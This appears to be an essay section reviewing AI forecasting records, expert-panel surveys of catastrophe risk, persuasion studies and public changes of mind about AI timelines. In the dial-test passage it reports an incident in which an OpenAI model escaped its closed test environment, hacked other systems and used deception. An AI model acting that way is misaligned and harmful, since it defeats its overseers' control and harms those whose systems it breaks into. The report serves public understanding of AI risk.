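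Experts also expected too much progress in climate technology. They predicted that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, and AI happened to be a field that progressed rapidly.

These results give superforecasters good reason to expect advanced AI sooner than they did. They are much less useful for judging danger, since accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The test was also limited because only some of the questions concerned AI. Individual forecasters did not beat simply predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow trends.

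Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. The specialists in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) expected faster progress and gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, and in November Levent Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd, a panel member who had argued that AGI might arrive by 2030, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

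Todd found that the heads of AI companies were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. His ranking is informal, since he scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's and chose which ones to discuss. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, which counts in favour of the economic sceptics.

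Some believers expected AI to advance faster than it has. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own predictions, but they had published numbers that anyone could check. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, while the best-known alarming scenario somewhat overestimated it, but neither error shows whether AI will stay under control.

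### How far the expert panel has moved

The panel questions the same people more than once, so it can measure directly whether they change their minds. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humanity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's rating hardly changed.

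Behind those averages, 15% of participants raised their ratings by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by more than one, and the other 74% stayed roughly where they were. Superforecasters had been more conservative and moved further, as people who had underestimated AI progress should. Higher ratings don't mean that anyone became more worried about catastrophe, because a technology can be hugely important without being dangerous. The second round also took place before the mathematical results and the warnings of the autumn.

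The next survey, in May and June, did ask about catastrophe, which it defined as the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These are the median experts' estimates that AI would cause one:

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The slow and rapid scenarios resemble those in the economists' survey. The experts put the odds of catastrophe by 2100 about 5.4 times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, so AI capability affects their risk estimates far more than it affected economists' growth forecasts. But raising a sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 20% would mean multiplying the odds by about 250, so proof of rapid progress would not close that gap. Panellists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed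 about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of a similar catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. The two projects recruited different people, so the panel's 5% doesn't show that experts have become less worried. Nobody has published a second round of the panel's catastrophe question, so the panel's results can't yet show whether anyone's estimate has changed.

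The panel has other weaknesses, because people find it hard to judge chances as small as 0.08% and no one will be able to check most of these answers for decades. Four leading AI models gave higher median estimates on a similar question in September, at 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. One AI model has matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test, but the models learned from the same human debate, so their estimates are not independent evidence.

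Trusting these numbers completely would not settle the priority premise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. Two people could accept every forecast and still disagree about whether ten more years of life are worth eight more percentage points of catastrophic risk.

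### A talk and a true story

Newcomers change their minds more easily than specialists do. At the Harvard book talk in March 2026, Soares spoke for 13 minutes, answered counterarguments from Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions. He and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded rose from about 50% to about 70%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

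| How much people knew beforehand | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts came from only two people. The rise among newcomers is more solid, but it has at least two possible explanations. They may have had the most to learn, or they may have heard a persuasive speaker before hearing a persuasive opponent. The study had no control group and no second speaker arguing that the danger is small. The follow-up survey came immediately after the talk, so it did not measure whether the change lasted. Only 89 of about 180 people completed both surveys, and one of the two researchers was also the speaker trying to persuade them.

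*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) suggests that an event can persuade people whom a warning doesn't. It describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

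For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says catastrophic risk no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

This fits the arithmetic, because someone who thinks company heads would issue warnings whether or not the danger was real learns nothing from a warning, but a break-in is harder to explain as salesmanship. It also fits the superforecasters' preference for concrete harms. But Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. The summary gives no sample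 sizes or scores, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or how much of it came from the story. Participants also heard the story as part of a persuasive script, with no sceptic to point out that testers had made mistakes.

Conservatives and liberals supported the six safety policies in the first round whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who mainly wants those policies may not need to change minds about extinction.

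### People who changed their minds in public

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) explains one of the clearest recent changes of mind. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reasons were AI's progress in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, and what that implied for AI research. Patel's earlier view had made such rapid progress unlikely, so the progress was a good test of that view.

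Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved the same way. A year earlier, his median for strong AGI was 2030, but by late November he expected superintelligence in 2027.

Single cases show that evidence can change a mind, but not how often it does. People notice when a podcaster announces a change of mind, while thousands who read the same news and kept their opinions write nothing. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, for working on much of the essay with him, so Patel's conclusion isn't independent of *AI 2027*.

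Patel changed his mind about how soon AI will become extremely capable. Someone who expects people to keep control could fully accept his new view and just expect a safe superintelligence sooner. When Kokotajlo and Erdil met on Patel's podcast two weeks later, they also disagreed about how well future AI would treat people and how much it matters that today's models mostly seem nice, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no bearing on either question.
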